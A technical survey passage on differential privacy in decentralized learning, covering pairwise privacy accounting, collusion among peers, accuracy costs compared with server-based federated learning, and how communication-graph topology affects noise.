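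For an individual pair, however, the formula is not a safe bound, because it adds up the loss from each message as if the messages carried separate noise, when they share it. In the chain, with noise added once, the formula puts the loss towards peer 3 at a third of the local loss after two messages, although peer 3 can already recover s₁ exactly. After five messages it gives four thirds of the local loss, which is more than s₁ can leak. The formula is more reliable on average, because an observer with k messages has k linear equations in the peers' noised values, so the exact losses of all the peers towards it add up to at most k local losses. For private averaging, the near-central result on expanders therefore still holds on average.

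An average doesn't guarantee anything to a particular peer, as Cyffers and colleagues point out. On random graphs, they find no gain over local DP for two peers who are neighbours. They suggest drawing a new graph after each gradient step, so that the same pair is rarely adjacent for long. In their tests with logistic regression, this spread the privacy loss more evenly across peers.

Cyffers, Bellet and Upadhyay (2024), in *Differentially Private Decentralized Learning with Random Walks*, returned to the token and derived a formula for every pair on any connected graph. For a symmetric, doubly stochastic W, the Rényi loss from u to v after T steps is at most of order

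(αT/σ²) · [ (ln T)/n² + (1/n) · Σₖ ((Wᵏ)ᵤᵥ − 1/n)/k ]

with k running from 1 upwards. The first term is the same for every pair and is all that remains on a complete graph. The sum compares the chance that a token leaving u is at v after k steps with the chance of 1/n that it would have after perfect mixing. Early steps count most, so the correction is positive for close peers and can be negative for distant ones.

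On synthetic graphs with 2,048 peers, the token leaked less than gossip to peers close to the sender. A gossiping peer sends its model to every neighbour in every round, but the token goes to only one. Gossip usually leaked less to distant peers, but on well-connected graphs, such as Erdős–Rényi graphs, the token leaked less at all distances. The gossip figures rest on the earlier analysis, so the differences for individual pairs are uncertain. Cyffers and colleagues warn that separate privacy budgets for each pair of peers can create a false sense of security.

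### Counting all the messages together

The chain shows what a reliable calculation has to do: take everything the observer receives, remove everything it can subtract, and measure the record's effect against the noise that is left. Bellet and colleagues turn this into one matrix expression. Let G be a table with one row for each peer's gradient in each round, and let Z be the table of noise. For every trust model above except central DP, and for the existing private decentralized algorithms the paper covers, the adversary's knowledge has the form

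AG + BZ

The matrices A and B contain the weights of each gradient and each noise vector in the adversary's observations. For local DP with independent noise, both matrices have rows for every message in the network. For pairwise network DP, they cover only the messages that one peer receives and that peer's own gradients and noise, which it knows.

In the chain, the unknowns after two rounds are the first noised gradient of peer 1 and the two noised gradients of peer 2. After peer 3 removes its own contribution, the messages it receives have weights (0, 1, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1) on these unknowns. Changing a record at peer 1 shifts the unknowns along (1, 0, 0). Only the projection of this shift onto the space spanned by the two weight vectors can affect what peer 3 sees. This projection already accounts for the subtraction, and its squared length is 0.1, whose square root is the 0.32 found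 earlier.

Over many rounds, a record can change each gradient in a different direction, and the accounting has to cover the worst combination. With independent noise, and with gradient changes of length at most 1, the theorem of Bellet and colleagues gives

μ² ≤ (1/σ²) · Σₛ Σₜ |Pₛₜ|

where P is the projection onto the row space of B, and s and t run over the rounds in which the record takes part. The method comes from *matrix factorization*, which earlier work used to account for correlated noise in centralized training. That work required a square, invertible, lower-triangular A. A peer that sees only some of the messages produces a rectangular one, so the authors had to extend the privacy proof. They also use the framework to design MAFALDA-SGD, which correlates each peer's noise over time.

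To measure the improvement, they took decentralized DP-SGD with one averaging step per gradient and compared their accounting with that of *Muffliato*. They used four graphs:

- an Erdős–Rényi graph with 100 peers and a link probability of 0.2
- a Facebook graph of one user's 148 friends
- a graph of 271 servers on the video platform PeerTube
- a graph of marriages between 15 Florentine families in the fifteenth century

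On all four, the older accounting showed no gain over local DP for peers one or two hops apart, while the new accounting gave a loss up to ten times smaller. At three hops or more, the new figure was at least 100 times smaller than the old one. These are Rényi losses, which are inversely proportional to the square of the noise, so a tenfold reduction lets each peer use about a third of the noise for the same loss, and a hundredfold reduction lets it use a tenth.

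On a dense graph, the largest gains apply to few pairs of peers. In an Erdős–Rényi graph with 100 peers and p = 0.2, only about 1.5% of pairs are three or more hops apart. A direct neighbour receives each new gradient protected by little more than the sender's own noise. If the sender has 20 neighbours and gives every model a weight of 1/21, the neighbours' latest noise adds only about 5% to the variance.

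### When the graph matches a trusted server

Better accounting alone does not show whether plain gossip can ever do as well as a trusted server. If each of n peers adds noise with standard deviation σ and a server releases only the average, the squared sensitivity over T rounds is T/n, compared with T under local DP. Koskela and Kulkarni show when gossip reaches T/n for an observer who reads one peer's outgoing model in every round.

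They start from the same projection. For one-parameter models, the squared sensitivity equals the largest value of Σₛ Σₜ cₛcₜMₛₜ, where M is the target peer's T × T block of P and each cₜ is +1 or −1, depending on whether the changed record pushes the gradient up or down in round t. Bellet and colleagues replace every entry of M by its absolute value, which gives the exact maximum when no entry is negative and too high a value otherwise. Finding the exact maximum is NP-hard in general, but Koskela and Kulkarni compute upper and lower bounds that agree within a few percent in their tests.

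When T is large, M depends almost entirely on the gap between two rounds and not on when they occur. A matrix with this property is called a *Toeplitz matrix*, and its behaviour follows from its response to rhythms. A rhythm θ = 0 means that the record pushes the same way every round, and θ = π means that it alternates. For observer i and target j, the condition uses a quantity that can be written as

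hᵢⱼ(θ) = |Gᵢⱼ(θ)|² / Σₖ |Gᵢₖ(θ)|², with G(θ) = (I − e^{iθ}W)⁻¹

In the exponent, i is the imaginary unit. The matrix G(θ) is separate from the table of gradients above. It describes how strongly each peer's contribution at frequency θ affects each other peer's model, so hᵢⱼ is peer j's share of the total. As θ approaches 0, every peer's share approaches 1/n, because a constant contribution eventually spreads evenly over the network. If hᵢⱼ(θ) is at most 1/n at every other frequency, the squared sensitivity is T/n plus or minus a term that doesn't grow with T. Anyone who knows W can check this condition before training.

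Koskela and Kulkarni tested the condition on their 50-peer Erdős–Rényi graphs, generating 200 graphs for each link probability. In each graph, they randomly picked a target, then one observer among its neighbours and one that was not a neighbour. No sampled pair of target and observer violated the condition on the well-connected graphs.

Rings do much worse. On a large ring of n peers with weights of 1/3, the condition fails for any observer within a distance of about 0.166n from the target. For 50 peers, the exact formula shows that it fails for the eight nearest peers on each side, or 16 of the other 49. The formula does not prove that the condition holds for the remaining 33, because it checks only low frequencies.

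The size of the violation also matters. For the peer next to the target on a large ring, the largest value of h is 3 − 2√2, or about 0.17, regardless of the number of peers. With 50 peers, the squared sensitivity can therefore grow as 0.17T, compared with 0.02T for a trusted server. Each peer needs almost three times the server-level noise, but less than half of what local DP requires. Adding peers steadily lowers the privacy loss on a graph that meets the condition, but not against this observer on the ring.

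The choice of observer limits what the T/n result means. An outsider who reads the model that peer i sends out sees an average plus peer i's own fresh noise. Peer i knows that noise and also receives its neighbours' models before averaging them. If the target is one of those neighbours, peer i gets the target's noised gradients almost directly. The trusted-server rate can therefore hold for the outsider while peer i learns far more. For a peer worried about its neighbours, the relevant result is the full pairwise calculation, where the gain for adjacent peers is small.

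### Collusion

Colluding peers pool the messages they receive and subtract all the noise they added themselves. In the matrix calculation, this adds rows to the view and deletes columns of noise. The deletion alone has a modest effect. If 10 of 50 peers collude, only 40 peers' noise remains, so the best possible long-run rate changes from T/50 to T/40 and μ rises by about 12%.

The extra messages can matter much more. If all of a peer's neighbours collude, they can isolate each of its noised gradients, and its protection is no better than under local DP. This takes two colluders on a ring and five on a 5-regular expander.

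In some protocols, collusion can remove differential privacy entirely. In one of Cyffers and Bellet's algorithms for computing sums on a ring, only one peer in every n − 1 adds noise, so two colluders on either side of a peer can often compute its exact contribution by comparing the token before and after it visits that peer. Cyffers and Bellet's random token on a complete graph protects peers better, since c colluders reduce the protection to roughly that of a network with n/c peers. With 20 colluders among 2,000 users, the rest have about the protection of a 100-user network.

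SecLDP handles collusion by letting the coalition reveal its seeds. Allouah and colleagues define a guarantee for each coalition size, up to full collusion. Under full collusion, no secret is hidden and only the local guarantee remains.

That local guarantee may be very weak if the peers have already used amplification to reduce their noise. If 50 peers set their noise so that μ = 1 at the trusted-server rate, their local μ is √50, or about 7, which is almost no protection. A network that relies on amplification should therefore report both values, since the local guarantee is the one that remains if a peer's neighbours collude or someone taps the links.

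### Gradients that depend on hidden models

In ordinary training, each peer computes its gradient at its current model, which depends on earlier data and noise from across the network. This doesn't complicate the privacy analysis under local DP, because the adversary can work out those models from the messages it reads. SecLDP also lets the adversary see all the messages. Under network DP, an observer sees only some of them, so most of the models stay hidden.

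Bellet and colleagues state their theorem for gradients that may depend arbitrarily on past information. Koskela and Kulkarni restate it for gradients that may depend only on the data, what the observer has already seen and independent randomness. They state that their formal guarantee excludes ordinary decentralized training, because its gradients depend on models the observer has not seen. Those models contain the target's data, along with noise that reaches the observer only later.

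The chain suggests that the restriction is necessary. The value of 0.32 applies only if peer 1's record reaches peer 3 through averaging alone. But peer 2 computes its second gradient at (s₁ + s₂ + s₃)/3, so a change in s₁ also changes that gradient. If the gradient step there shifts by twice as much as the model does and in the same direction, and clipping doesn't interfere, peer 2's message contains s₁ in full instead of s₁/3. The noise in what peer 3 sees has a standard deviation of √2, so μ is 0.71, more than double 0.32. It can't exceed the local value of 1, because everything peer 3 sees is computed from noised gradients.

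Cyffers and Bellet's proof for gradient descent handles this dependence differently. It lets each gradient depend on the current token, but requires that a gradient step never move two models further apart. This holds for smooth convex losses with a small enough learning rate, but not for neural networks in general. The later analysis of random walks relies on the same property.

Koskela and Kulkarni still use their formula to set the noise in their accuracy theorem and in an experiment on MNIST images of handwritten digits, but they note that the formal guarantee may not cover that use. For neural networks, the ε values these methods give against a single peer are therefore estimates. A peer that needs a proven guarantee has to set its noise for an adversary who sees every message, under local DP or SecLDP.

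## How much accuracy does DP-SGD cost compared with centralized federated learning?

The accuracy loss depends mostly on whether participants in the centralized system trust the server with their raw updates. A trusted server can add noise once, which makes the model far more accurate than one trained by peers who add noise to every message. Most of that advantage disappears if participants don't trust the server, because each of them must then add noise before uploading. Much of the gap usually attributed to decentralization therefore comes from the lack of a trusted server, and would remain if the peers used an untrusted one.

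### Three kinds of server

A *trusted server* receives clipped updates without noise, sums them and adds noise to the total. Participants have to trust it not to misuse or leak the updates. *Private Computation Space* (2026), a platform for training models across farms, reduces the trust required by running the server in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor whose memory the machine's owner can't read.

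*Secure aggregation* uses cryptography to let the server see only the sum of the updates. *DisAgg* (2026) describes how each participant adds a small share of noise, so that the shares add up to what a trusted server would have added. If 100 participants need a total standard deviation of sC, each adds noise with a standard deviation of sC/10, because variances add. The sum is then as private and as accurate as with a trusted server. But anyone who got past the cryptography would find each update with only a tenth of the noise it needs. The total noise also shrinks when participants drop out. Losing 20 of the 100 reduces its standard deviation by about 11%.

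A *local-noise server* receives updates that already contain enough noise to protect them individually, so participants don't have to trust it. Their guarantee is local DP. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *From Centralized to Decentralized Federated Learning*, treat a server and its clients as a star-shaped decentralized network. This view is natural under local DP because the server is one more party that the noise has to protect against.

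According to *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), federated learning systems in practice report a central privacy guarantee. Many papers on decentralized learning report a local one. The same ε in two papers can therefore correspond to very different amounts of noise.

### The noise in one training step

Suppose 100 peers each draw a batch of 50 records and use noise multiplier s. A trusted server would work with the same 5,000 gradients, and each record would have the same chance of entering the batch. The same s therefore gives the same ε in both cases, although each guarantee holds against a different adversary.

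| Where the noise enters | Noise in each coordinate of the mean gradient |
|---|---|
| Trusted server adds it once | sC/5,000 |
| 100 participants add shares under secure aggregation | sC/5,000 |
| 100 participants each add full local noise | sC/500 |
| One peer's own update, before averaging | sC/50 |

Each peer adds noise of sC to a sum of 50 gradients, so the mean has noise of sC/50. Averaging 100 such updates divides the noise by √100, giving sC/500. The trusted server adds noise of sC once, to a sum of 5,000 gradients, so its mean has noise of sC/5,000.

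The figure of sC/500 applies to both a local-noise server and a peer-to-peer network. Doubly stochastic gossip preserves the mean of the models, so the network's mean model receives exactly as much new noise per step as the server's model. Both therefore have the same tenfold gap to the trusted server.

Without a server, the peers' models also differ from that mean. A peer with five neighbours and equal weights of 1/6 averages only six updates, so after one exchange its model contains new noise of about sC/122. Later exchanges bring this noise closer to sC/500, but each round adds more. Each peer's model is therefore noisier than the network mean, by an amount that depends on the graph, and this extra noise accounts for the accuracy lost by removing the server.

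### What the convex rates predict

Theory gives the clearest comparison for strongly convex problems, in which the loss has a single minimum and curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount. Allouah and colleagues cite lower bounds on the excess loss, meaning how far the trained model's loss lies above the minimum. For a model with d parameters and n users, and ignoring constants, no algorithm can do better than

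- d/(n²ε²) with a trusted server
- d/(nε²) under local DP

These bounds apply to guarantees that cover all of a user's data. At the same ε, the error with n peers is n times larger under local DP than with a trusted server, so 50 peers have 50 times the error. Because the error falls with the square of ε, 50 peers need an ε about 7 (√50) times larger to match the trusted server.

*Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) derives the same factor from privacy accounting. If n participants use a given noise scale and clipping threshold, a local budget of ε for each corresponds to a central budget of about ε/√n. For the same training run with 50 participants, one paper could therefore report a local ε of 7 and another a central ε of 1. The √n factor is exact for μ but only approximate for ε, which is why ε fell by a factor of nearly nine, rather than about seven, in the earlier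 example of averaging 50 numbers.

Allouah and colleagues also measured the gap, with 16 users on a ring, a grid and a complete graph. Their central baseline runs the same decentralized training on the same graph, without a server, but adds only enough noise to protect the average of the models. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of the trust model. On a least-squares problem and a logistic regression, training with full local noise ended with a loss about ten times that of DECOR, their correlated-noise method, which came close to the central baseline. This gap is roughly in line with the factor of 16 in the theory. On MNIST, with a one-hidden-layer neural network, local noise lowered accuracy by almost 10 percentage points at the tightest privacy budget.

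### An adversary who watches one peer

Koskela and Kulkarni calculate how accurate training can be when the noise only has to protect against an observer who reads one peer's outgoing model in every round. Their theorem covers smooth, strongly convex losses and peers that use their full dataset at every step. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the excess loss is at most

(d ln(1/δ)/ε²) · [H/(nm) + b/(nmT) + LH/(m²γT) + Lb/(m²γT²)] + Lζ²/(m²γ²T²) + (LR²/γ) · exp(−cγmT/L)

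Here m and L are the smallest and largest curvature of the loss, γ is the spectral gap, T is the number of rounds, and R is the distance from the starting model to the best one. ζ² measures how much the peers' gradients differ at the best model, b depends only on W, and c is a constant. H is the largest share hᵢⱼ(θ) that any peer has in any other peer's model at any frequency.

After many rounds, only the H/(nm) term remains. If W meets the condition for the trusted-server rate, H is 1/n and the error is proportional to 1/(ε²n²), as with a trusted server. If H is 1, the error is proportional to 1/(ε²n), as under local DP. On a large ring, H is about 0.17, the peak share of a direct neighbour. With 50 peers, the ring's lasting error is therefore about 8.6 times that of a trusted server, compared with 50 times under local DP. With 500 peers it is about 86 times, because H stays at about 0.17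 instead of falling as 1/n.

The other terms vanish with time, but slowly on a poorly connected graph. The term LH/(m²γT) is nL/(mγT) times as large as the lasting term. The two graphs in Koskela and Kulkarni's experiment have gaps of γ = 0.17 and γ = 0.64, and reducing LH/(m²γT) to a given fraction of the lasting term takes nearly four times as many rounds on the first graph as on the second.

In that experiment, Koskela and Kulkarni trained a logistic regression, with a penalty on large weights, to recognize MNIST digits. The 50 peers had identically distributed data and were connected in Erdős–Rényi graphs with link probabilities of 0.15 and 0.6. Koskela and Kulkarni compared plain gossip with centralized private training and with DECOR, at ε = 0.3 and ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁵. They tuned the learning rate separately for each method and setting, and averaged five runs. In each run they picked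 a target peer at random and set the noise according to the nearby observer that could learn the most.

Gossip on the sparser graph did not reach the accuracy of centralized training at ε = 0.3, but at ε = 2 the two were practically indistinguishable even on that graph. The theorem suggests that this is because every privacy term is proportional to 1/ε². These terms are about 44 times smaller at ε = 2 than at ε = 0.3, so the extra error from slow mixing becomes too small to notice. Gossip's advantage over DECOR also shrank as ε grew.

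However, gossip's noise only had to protect against someone watching one peer, whereas DECOR's had to satisfy SecLDP, which covers an eavesdropper on the whole network. Gossip matched the trusted server's accuracy because each peer added only about a seventh of the noise that local DP requires. If the privacy loss follows the trusted-server rate, noise that gives ε = 2 against someone watching one peer gives an ε of roughly 15 to 20 against someone who reads all the traffic.

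In addition, the theorem applies to the average of all the peers' models, which no peer holds. The ε values for gossip remain estimates because the privacy proof does not cover ordinary training.

The choice of privacy accountant can also look like a difference in accuracy when results are compared at the same ε. Koskela and Kulkarni trained on a 10 × 10 grid and computed ε for the same runs with their own method and with that of Bellet and colleagues. Bellet and colleagues' method gave higher values of ε for the same accuracy.

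### Bounds for neural networks

For neural networks, theory usually bounds the average squared length of the gradient, which approaches zero as training settles. PrivSGP-VR, which Zhu and colleagues published in 2024, has a bound proportional to

√(d ln(1/δ)) / (√n · J · ε)

where J is the number of records at each of n peers. The method adds variance reduction to push-sum averaging. Each peer stores the last gradient it computed for every record. When it draws a record, it subtracts the stored gradient from the new one and adds the average of all the stored gradients. This removes much of the random error that comes from sampling records, but it doesn't remove the privacy noise.

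Zhu and colleagues point out that the bound matches those of server-client methods, but the methods they compare it with use a local-noise server. A trusted server that pooled all nJ records would have nJ in the denominator instead of √n · J. By this measure, 50 peers with 1,000 records each do as well as a trusted server with about 7,100 records, although together they hold 50,000. This is still a gain over training alone under the same guarantee. The earlier method A(DP)²SGD has no such gain in theory, because its bound for a per-peer budget is no better than that of a single peer with J records.

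The bound also implies a best number of iterations, because longer training needs more noise in every step. For 16 peers training ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, on the CIFAR-10 photographs at ε = 3, the formula gave about 3,120 iterations. Zhu and colleagues found that this number gave better accuracy than 500, 1,125, 6,250 or 12,500. In a separate test on a 16-peer ring at the same ε, PrivSGP-VR converged faster than A(DP)²SGD and another decentralized method, DP²-SGD.

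In another of their tests, with the noise variance held fixed, each doubling of the number of peers from 8 to 64 gave similar accuracy in half the iterations. But the peers were dividing one dataset, so each doubling also halved the number of records per peer. According to the paper's noise formula, this weakens privacy, raising ε by a factor of √2 with each doubling, or 2.8 from 8 peers to 64. The guarantee of ε = 3 in the other experiments holds only if no gradient is longer than 10, the maximum that Zhu and colleagues estimated and used to set the noise. PrivSGP-VR has no clipping step to enforce this limit.

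DP-CSGP, which Zhu and colleagues introduced in December 2025, has the same bound even though its peers compress their messages. The proof requires each peer to hold at least

c · √(d ln(1/δ)) · n^(5/2) / ε

records, where c is an unspecified constant. The experiments trained ResNet-18, which has about 11 million parameters, with 10 peers and 5,000 images per peer. At ε = 3 and the paper's δ of 10⁻⁴, the condition would require about a million images per peer if c were 1. The bound therefore says little about how well this network should train.

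In experiments, DP-CSGP reached about the same accuracy as DP²-SGD while sending far less data. This held for ResNet-18 at ε = 1, 3 and 10, and for a small MNIST network at ε = 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Accuracy fell as ε decreased. Neither PrivSGP-VR nor DP-CSGP was compared with server-based training, so these results can be used to compare decentralized methods, but not to measure how much accuracy is lost by decentralizing.

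### Training with and without a server

A full comparison would train the same deep network at the same ε with a trusted server, with a server whose clients add noise locally, and with peers connected in several different graphs. Recent experiments cover parts of this comparison.

*Private Computation Space* keeps the server and changes only where noise is added. In one deployment, ten Californian weather stations trained a recurrent neural network to predict the next day's evapotranspiration (the water that soil and plants lose to the air), scored by R², the share of the variation that the model explains. In the other, three farms trained a network to outline leaves in 1,090 photographs, scored by the overlap between the predicted and true outlines. In both, the privacy guarantee (ε) covers a single record.

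| Training method | Evapotranspiration (R²) | Leaf outlines (overlap) |
|---|---|---|
| All data pooled, no noise | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Federated, no noise | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Federated, noise at a trusted server | 0.84 at ε ≈ 10.5 | 0.71 at ε ≥ 10 |
| Federated, noise at each participant | 0.83 at ε ≈ 63 | 0.55 at ε = 100 |
| Best site training alone, no noise | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Worst site training alone, no noise | 0.77 | 0.58 |

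Keeping the data at the sites lowered the score by only 0.01 on either task. Nearly all the loss came from the noise, and the loss was much greater when the participants added the noise themselves. For the weather stations, training with local noise needed an ε about six times larger to reach a similar result, while the simple rule predicts a factor of √10, or 3.2. For the leaf images, training with local noise failed even at ε = 100, which provides almost no privacy guarantee.

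The last two rows matter to anyone deciding whether to take part, because a site that trains alone and never shares its model doesn't need noise. Even with a trusted server, private training gave the best sites a slightly worse model than they could have trained alone, though it helped the worst sites considerably. With local noise, no farm gained anything on the leaf task.

In the weather deployment, accuracy also depended heavily on how many updates the server averaged at a time. In some runs, the server did not wait for every station. Training collapsed when it averaged three or fewer updates, even though the noise was central. With eight, R² was between 0.85 and 0.87.

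Secure aggregation had the expected advantage over local noise on a simpler task, giving a lower test loss at every ε tested in a regression experiment in *Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (2026). The task was easy enough that the difference hardly mattered by ε = 0.6, where both methods had an R² close to 0.9999.

Measuring how much accuracy is lost by removing the server requires keeping the noise local and changing only the network. In *DPDL*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained small convolutional networks on a complete graph and on a bipartite graph, where peers are split into two groups and linked only to peers in the other group. The complete graph with equal weights can stand in for a server with local noise because it gives every peer the plain average. With plain private decentralized SGD on MNIST at ε =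 1, accuracy on the two graphs differed by at most two percentage points, and neither graph was consistently better. This difference is small compared with the losses from local noise in the farm deployments and in Allouah and colleagues' test.

At ε = 0.25 with very uneven data, the complete graph's accuracy was 7 points lower than the bipartite graph's for 20 peers and 10 points lower for 30. The theory predicts the opposite, because the complete graph averages better and that should reduce the noise. Yuan and colleagues used one learning rate for all their MNIST runs, so poor tuning might explain the reversal.

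### Small local datasets

Under local DP, the noise in a peer's averaged gradient is roughly C√T/(Jμ), where T is now the number of training steps. Averaging over n peers divides this noise by √n, so the noise in the network mean falls as the network grows if new peers bring new data. If the same data is instead split among more peers, J shrinks faster than √n grows, and the noise rises. The table below covers 50,000 records divided among different numbers of peers, with 2,000 steps and μ = 1. It assumes batches large enough for the approximation to hold.

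| Peers | Records per peer | One peer's update | Average of all peers' updates | Trusted server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5,000 | 0.009C | 0.003C | 0.0009C |
| 50 | 1,000 | 0.045C | 0.006C | 0.0009C |
| 500 | 100 | 0.45C | 0.020C | 0.0009C |

The way the records are divided makes no difference with a trusted server, because the server hides each record among all 50,000. The gap between the server and the network mean therefore grows from a factor of about 3 with 10 peers to about 22 with 500.

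Unequal dataset sizes make this worse. Suppose 25 of 50 peers hold 1,000 records each and the other 25 hold only 100 each. At the same privacy level, each small peer has to add ten times as much noise. With equal weights, the network mean has about seven times as much noise as it would if all 50 peers held 1,000 records. Leaving out the small peers would cut that noise to a fifth. A server can instead cut it to about a quarter by weighting each update by dataset size, which Li and colleagues describe as the usual practice. Doubly stochastic gossip weights all peers equally, so peers would have to scale their gradients by these weights before adding noise.

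### Data that differ between peers

Differences between the peers' data slow training even without noise, because local steps pull the peers' models apart and gossip on a sparse graph only partly brings them back together. Li and colleagues note that gossip averaging can converge slowly in this situation. In Koskela and Kulkarni's theorem, the term with ζ²/γ² represents this effect. After the same number of rounds, it is about 14 times larger on the sparser of their two graphs than on the denser one. Their experiment could not show this effect because the peers' data were identically distributed.

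Yuan and colleagues varied the number of peers and how unevenly the ten digits were spread among them. The peers always divided the same training set. The table gives the MNIST accuracy of plain private decentralized SGD on the bipartite graph.

| ε | Spread of digits | 10 peers | 20 peers | 30 peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moderately uneven | 87.2% | 86.3% | 86.0% |
| 1 | Very uneven | 83.4% | 81.1% | 82.4% |
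| 0.25 | Moderately uneven | 88.8% | 87.8% | 77.2% |
| 0.25 | Very uneven | 83.5% | 79.0% | 69.7% |

At ε = 1, going from 10 peers to 30 lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and the more uneven data lowered it by four or five. At ε = 0.25, the larger network lowered it by 12 to 14 points and the more uneven data by five to nine, so the two problems compound under a tight privacy budget. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2, with very uneven data, accuracy fell from 48.2% with 10 peers to 37.2% with 30.

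A better algorithm can recover some of the lost accuracy. In DPDL, each peer sends its model to its neighbours, which compute gradients for that model on their own data, add noise and send them back. The peer then adjusts each gradient according to how closely its direction matches that of the peer's own gradient. For 30 peers with very uneven data, this raised MNIST accuracy from 69.7% to 90.9% at ε = 0.25, and from 82.4% to 95.0% at ε = 1.

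DPDL uses the data more often, however. In each round, a peer sends a separate noised gradient to every neighbour, and an adversary who reads all the messages sees all of these gradients. The peer also computes its own gradient without noise to guide the update. A local guarantee must account for all these uses, so DPDL's accuracy can be fairly compared with that of plain decentralized SGD only if the stated ε covers them.

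## Which communication graphs lose less accuracy under the noise?

Under local DP, each peer adds the same amount of noise whatever the graph, so the graph affects only how well averaging cancels it. A graph that mixes quickly cancels the noise almost as well as a complete graph, even if each peer has only four or five neighbours. A long ring cancels much less of the noise in the peers' individual models, although the average of those models is unaffected. In experiments, sparse graphs have lowered accuracy mainly when the peers held different kinds of data.

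### How independent noise spreads

Set the gradients aside and follow the noise in a single parameter. If gradients are measured in units of C/B, the noise in each coordinate of g̃ has standard deviation σ, the noise multiplier. Let x(t) list the errors that past noise has left in the n peers' copies of the parameter, and let ξ(t) list the peers' new noise. One round then gives

x(t+1) = W(x(t) − η ξ(t))

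Doubly stochastic averaging preserves the network mean, so new noise moves the mean only by η times the average of n independent draws. This shift has variance η²σ²/n on every graph.

The graph determines how far each peer's model strays from the mean. For a symmetric W, any disagreement is a mixture of n − 1 patterns, one for each eigenvalue λ other than the leading 1. In every round, each pattern receives new noise with variance η²σ², and averaging then multiplies the pattern by λ. Its variance v settles where v = λ²(v + η²σ²), or v = η²σ² · λ²/(1 − λ²). Adding up the patterns and dividing by n gives the variance of a typical peer's deviation from the mean:

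η²σ² · (1/n) Σ λ²/(1 − λ²)

On a complete graph, no peer's model deviates from the mean model, because every peer holds the exact mean after averaging. On the ring of 50 peers with weights of 1/3, the variance of this deviation is about 5.7η²σ². The noise variance of the mean grows by 0.02η²σ² per round, so it takes 285 rounds to reach the same level. On larger rings, the variance of the deviation grows in proportion to the number of peers, reaching about 62η²σ² with 500 peers.

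### One peer's model or the average of all

In real training, gradients pull the models back towards the minimum, so the noise in the mean also stops growing. For a quadratic loss with curvature m, which source of noise is larger depends on the learning rate. On the 50-peer ring with ηm = 0.01, the noise in a peer's deviation from the mean settles at 2.8η²σ² and the noise in the mean at 1.0η²σ², so most of the noise in a peer's model comes from poor mixing. With ηm = 0.001, the noise in the mean is larger, at 10η²σ² compared with 5.0η²σ² for the deviation. Lowering the learning rate towards the end of training therefore reduces the penalty for a sparse graph.

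Peers can also keep averaging their models after they stop training. On the ring, 130 extra rounds cut the deviation from 5.7η²σ² to about 0.96η²σ². On a 5 × 10 torus, which starts at 0.46η²σ², 20 extra rounds cut it to 0.01η²σ². These rounds use no privacy budget under local DP, but under network DP an observer can learn more from the extra messages. A peer that will use its own model needs this step more than someone who can collect and average all the models.

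### Why the spectral gap can mislead

The convergence bound that Takezawa and colleagues proved in June 2026 also contains the sum over all the eigenvalues. Independent noise spreads evenly over every pattern, so the proof can use the average over the patterns, most of which fade quickly. Earlier bounds used only the largest term, λ²/(1 − λ²) for the slowest pattern, as if all the noise fell into that pattern.

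The table shows the results of both calculations for networks of 50 peers. The star has one hub linked to the other 49 peers and uses Metropolis–Hastings weights, while the other graphs use equal weights. The figures for the random graph are limits for large networks. The last column gives the factor, ignoring constants, that multiplies the squared differences between the peers' gradients in the bound.

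| Graph | Models sent per round | Noise factor, all eigenvalues | Noise factor, slowest pattern only | Factor for data differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 100 | 5.7 | 94 | 9,000 |
| Star | 98 | 23 | 24 | 610 |
| 5 × 10 torus | 200 | 0.46 | 5.8 | 40 |
| Random, 5 neighbours each | 250 | 0.28 | 2.3 | 7.4 |
| Complete | 2,450 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The spectral gap ranks the ring and the star in the wrong order. The star's gap of 0.02 is nearly four times the ring's, which should mean less noise, but its peers end up with four times as much noise variance as the ring's. The gap measures only how fast the slowest pattern of disagreement between peers fades. In the star, 48 of the 49 patterns fade at that slowest rate, 2% per round, while only two of the ring's patterns fade at its slowest rate. Each outer peer in the star gives 98% of the weight to its own model, so it keeps most of its own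 noise.

Takezawa and colleagues find that the noise factor for a ring grows linearly with the number of peers, n, while the older factor grows quadratically. For a torus, their factor grows logarithmically and the older one linearly. In their bound for neural networks with similar data at every peer, the number of rounds before the graph's effect becomes minor therefore grows as n⁵ on a ring, compared with n⁷ in the older analysis. Doubling the number of peers still multiplies those rounds by 32, so large rings remain a poor choice.

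Two experiments tested the prediction. In the first, 200 nodes that all had the same data trained on MNIST. The other eigenvalues of the gossip matrix varied while the spectral gap stayed fixed, and the final loss rose with the sum. In the second, 25 nodes trained a small image classifier on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. Accuracy fell as the sum grew, whether the nodes had similar or different data.

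Neither experiment added privacy noise, and the paper does not discuss it. The theorem assumes that gradient noise is independent across peers, with zero mean and bounded variance. The noise added in DP-SGD meets these conditions, but clipping can bias the gradients, which the theorem does not allow. With that caveat, the result is relevant to private training because the added noise is so large. For the 124,000-parameter model described earlier, with σ = 1 and batches of 50, the privacy noise has about 2,500 times the largest variance that batch sampling can produce.

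However, more noise doesn't make the choice of graph more important relative to the unavoidable error. In the bound for strongly convex losses, the noise in the mean and the noise from poor mixing both grow with σ². A tighter privacy budget therefore widens the gap between two graphs mainly by increasing all the noise, as in the earlier MNIST test at ε = 0.3 and ε = 2.

### Why different data do more damage

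The last column of the table is much larger than the noise columns because data differences, unlike noise, push in the same direction every round. If the peers' gradients differ by a fixed amount D along the slowest pattern of the 50-peer ring, the disagreement grows to about 189ηD. Independent noise leaves a typical disagreement of only 9.7ησ in that pattern. Takezawa and colleagues consider the dependence on the spectral gap unavoidable for data differences in decentralized SGD.

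Heavy privacy noise can still outweigh the differences between peers' gradients. In the example with 124,000 parameters, the noise term in the ring's bound is larger than the term for these differences unless the gradients typically differ from their average by more than about 0.18C. Differences that large are plausible when each peer holds only one or two classes.

Palmieri, Valerio and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *How Network Topology and Data Heterogeneity Shape Decentralized Learning*. They trained a neural network on MNIST with 30 nodes connected in five ways: a complete graph, a ring, a random graph with four neighbours per node, a less regular random graph, and a Barabási–Albert graph, which has a few highly connected hubs. When all the nodes had similar data, the learning curves were nearly identical across the five graphs.

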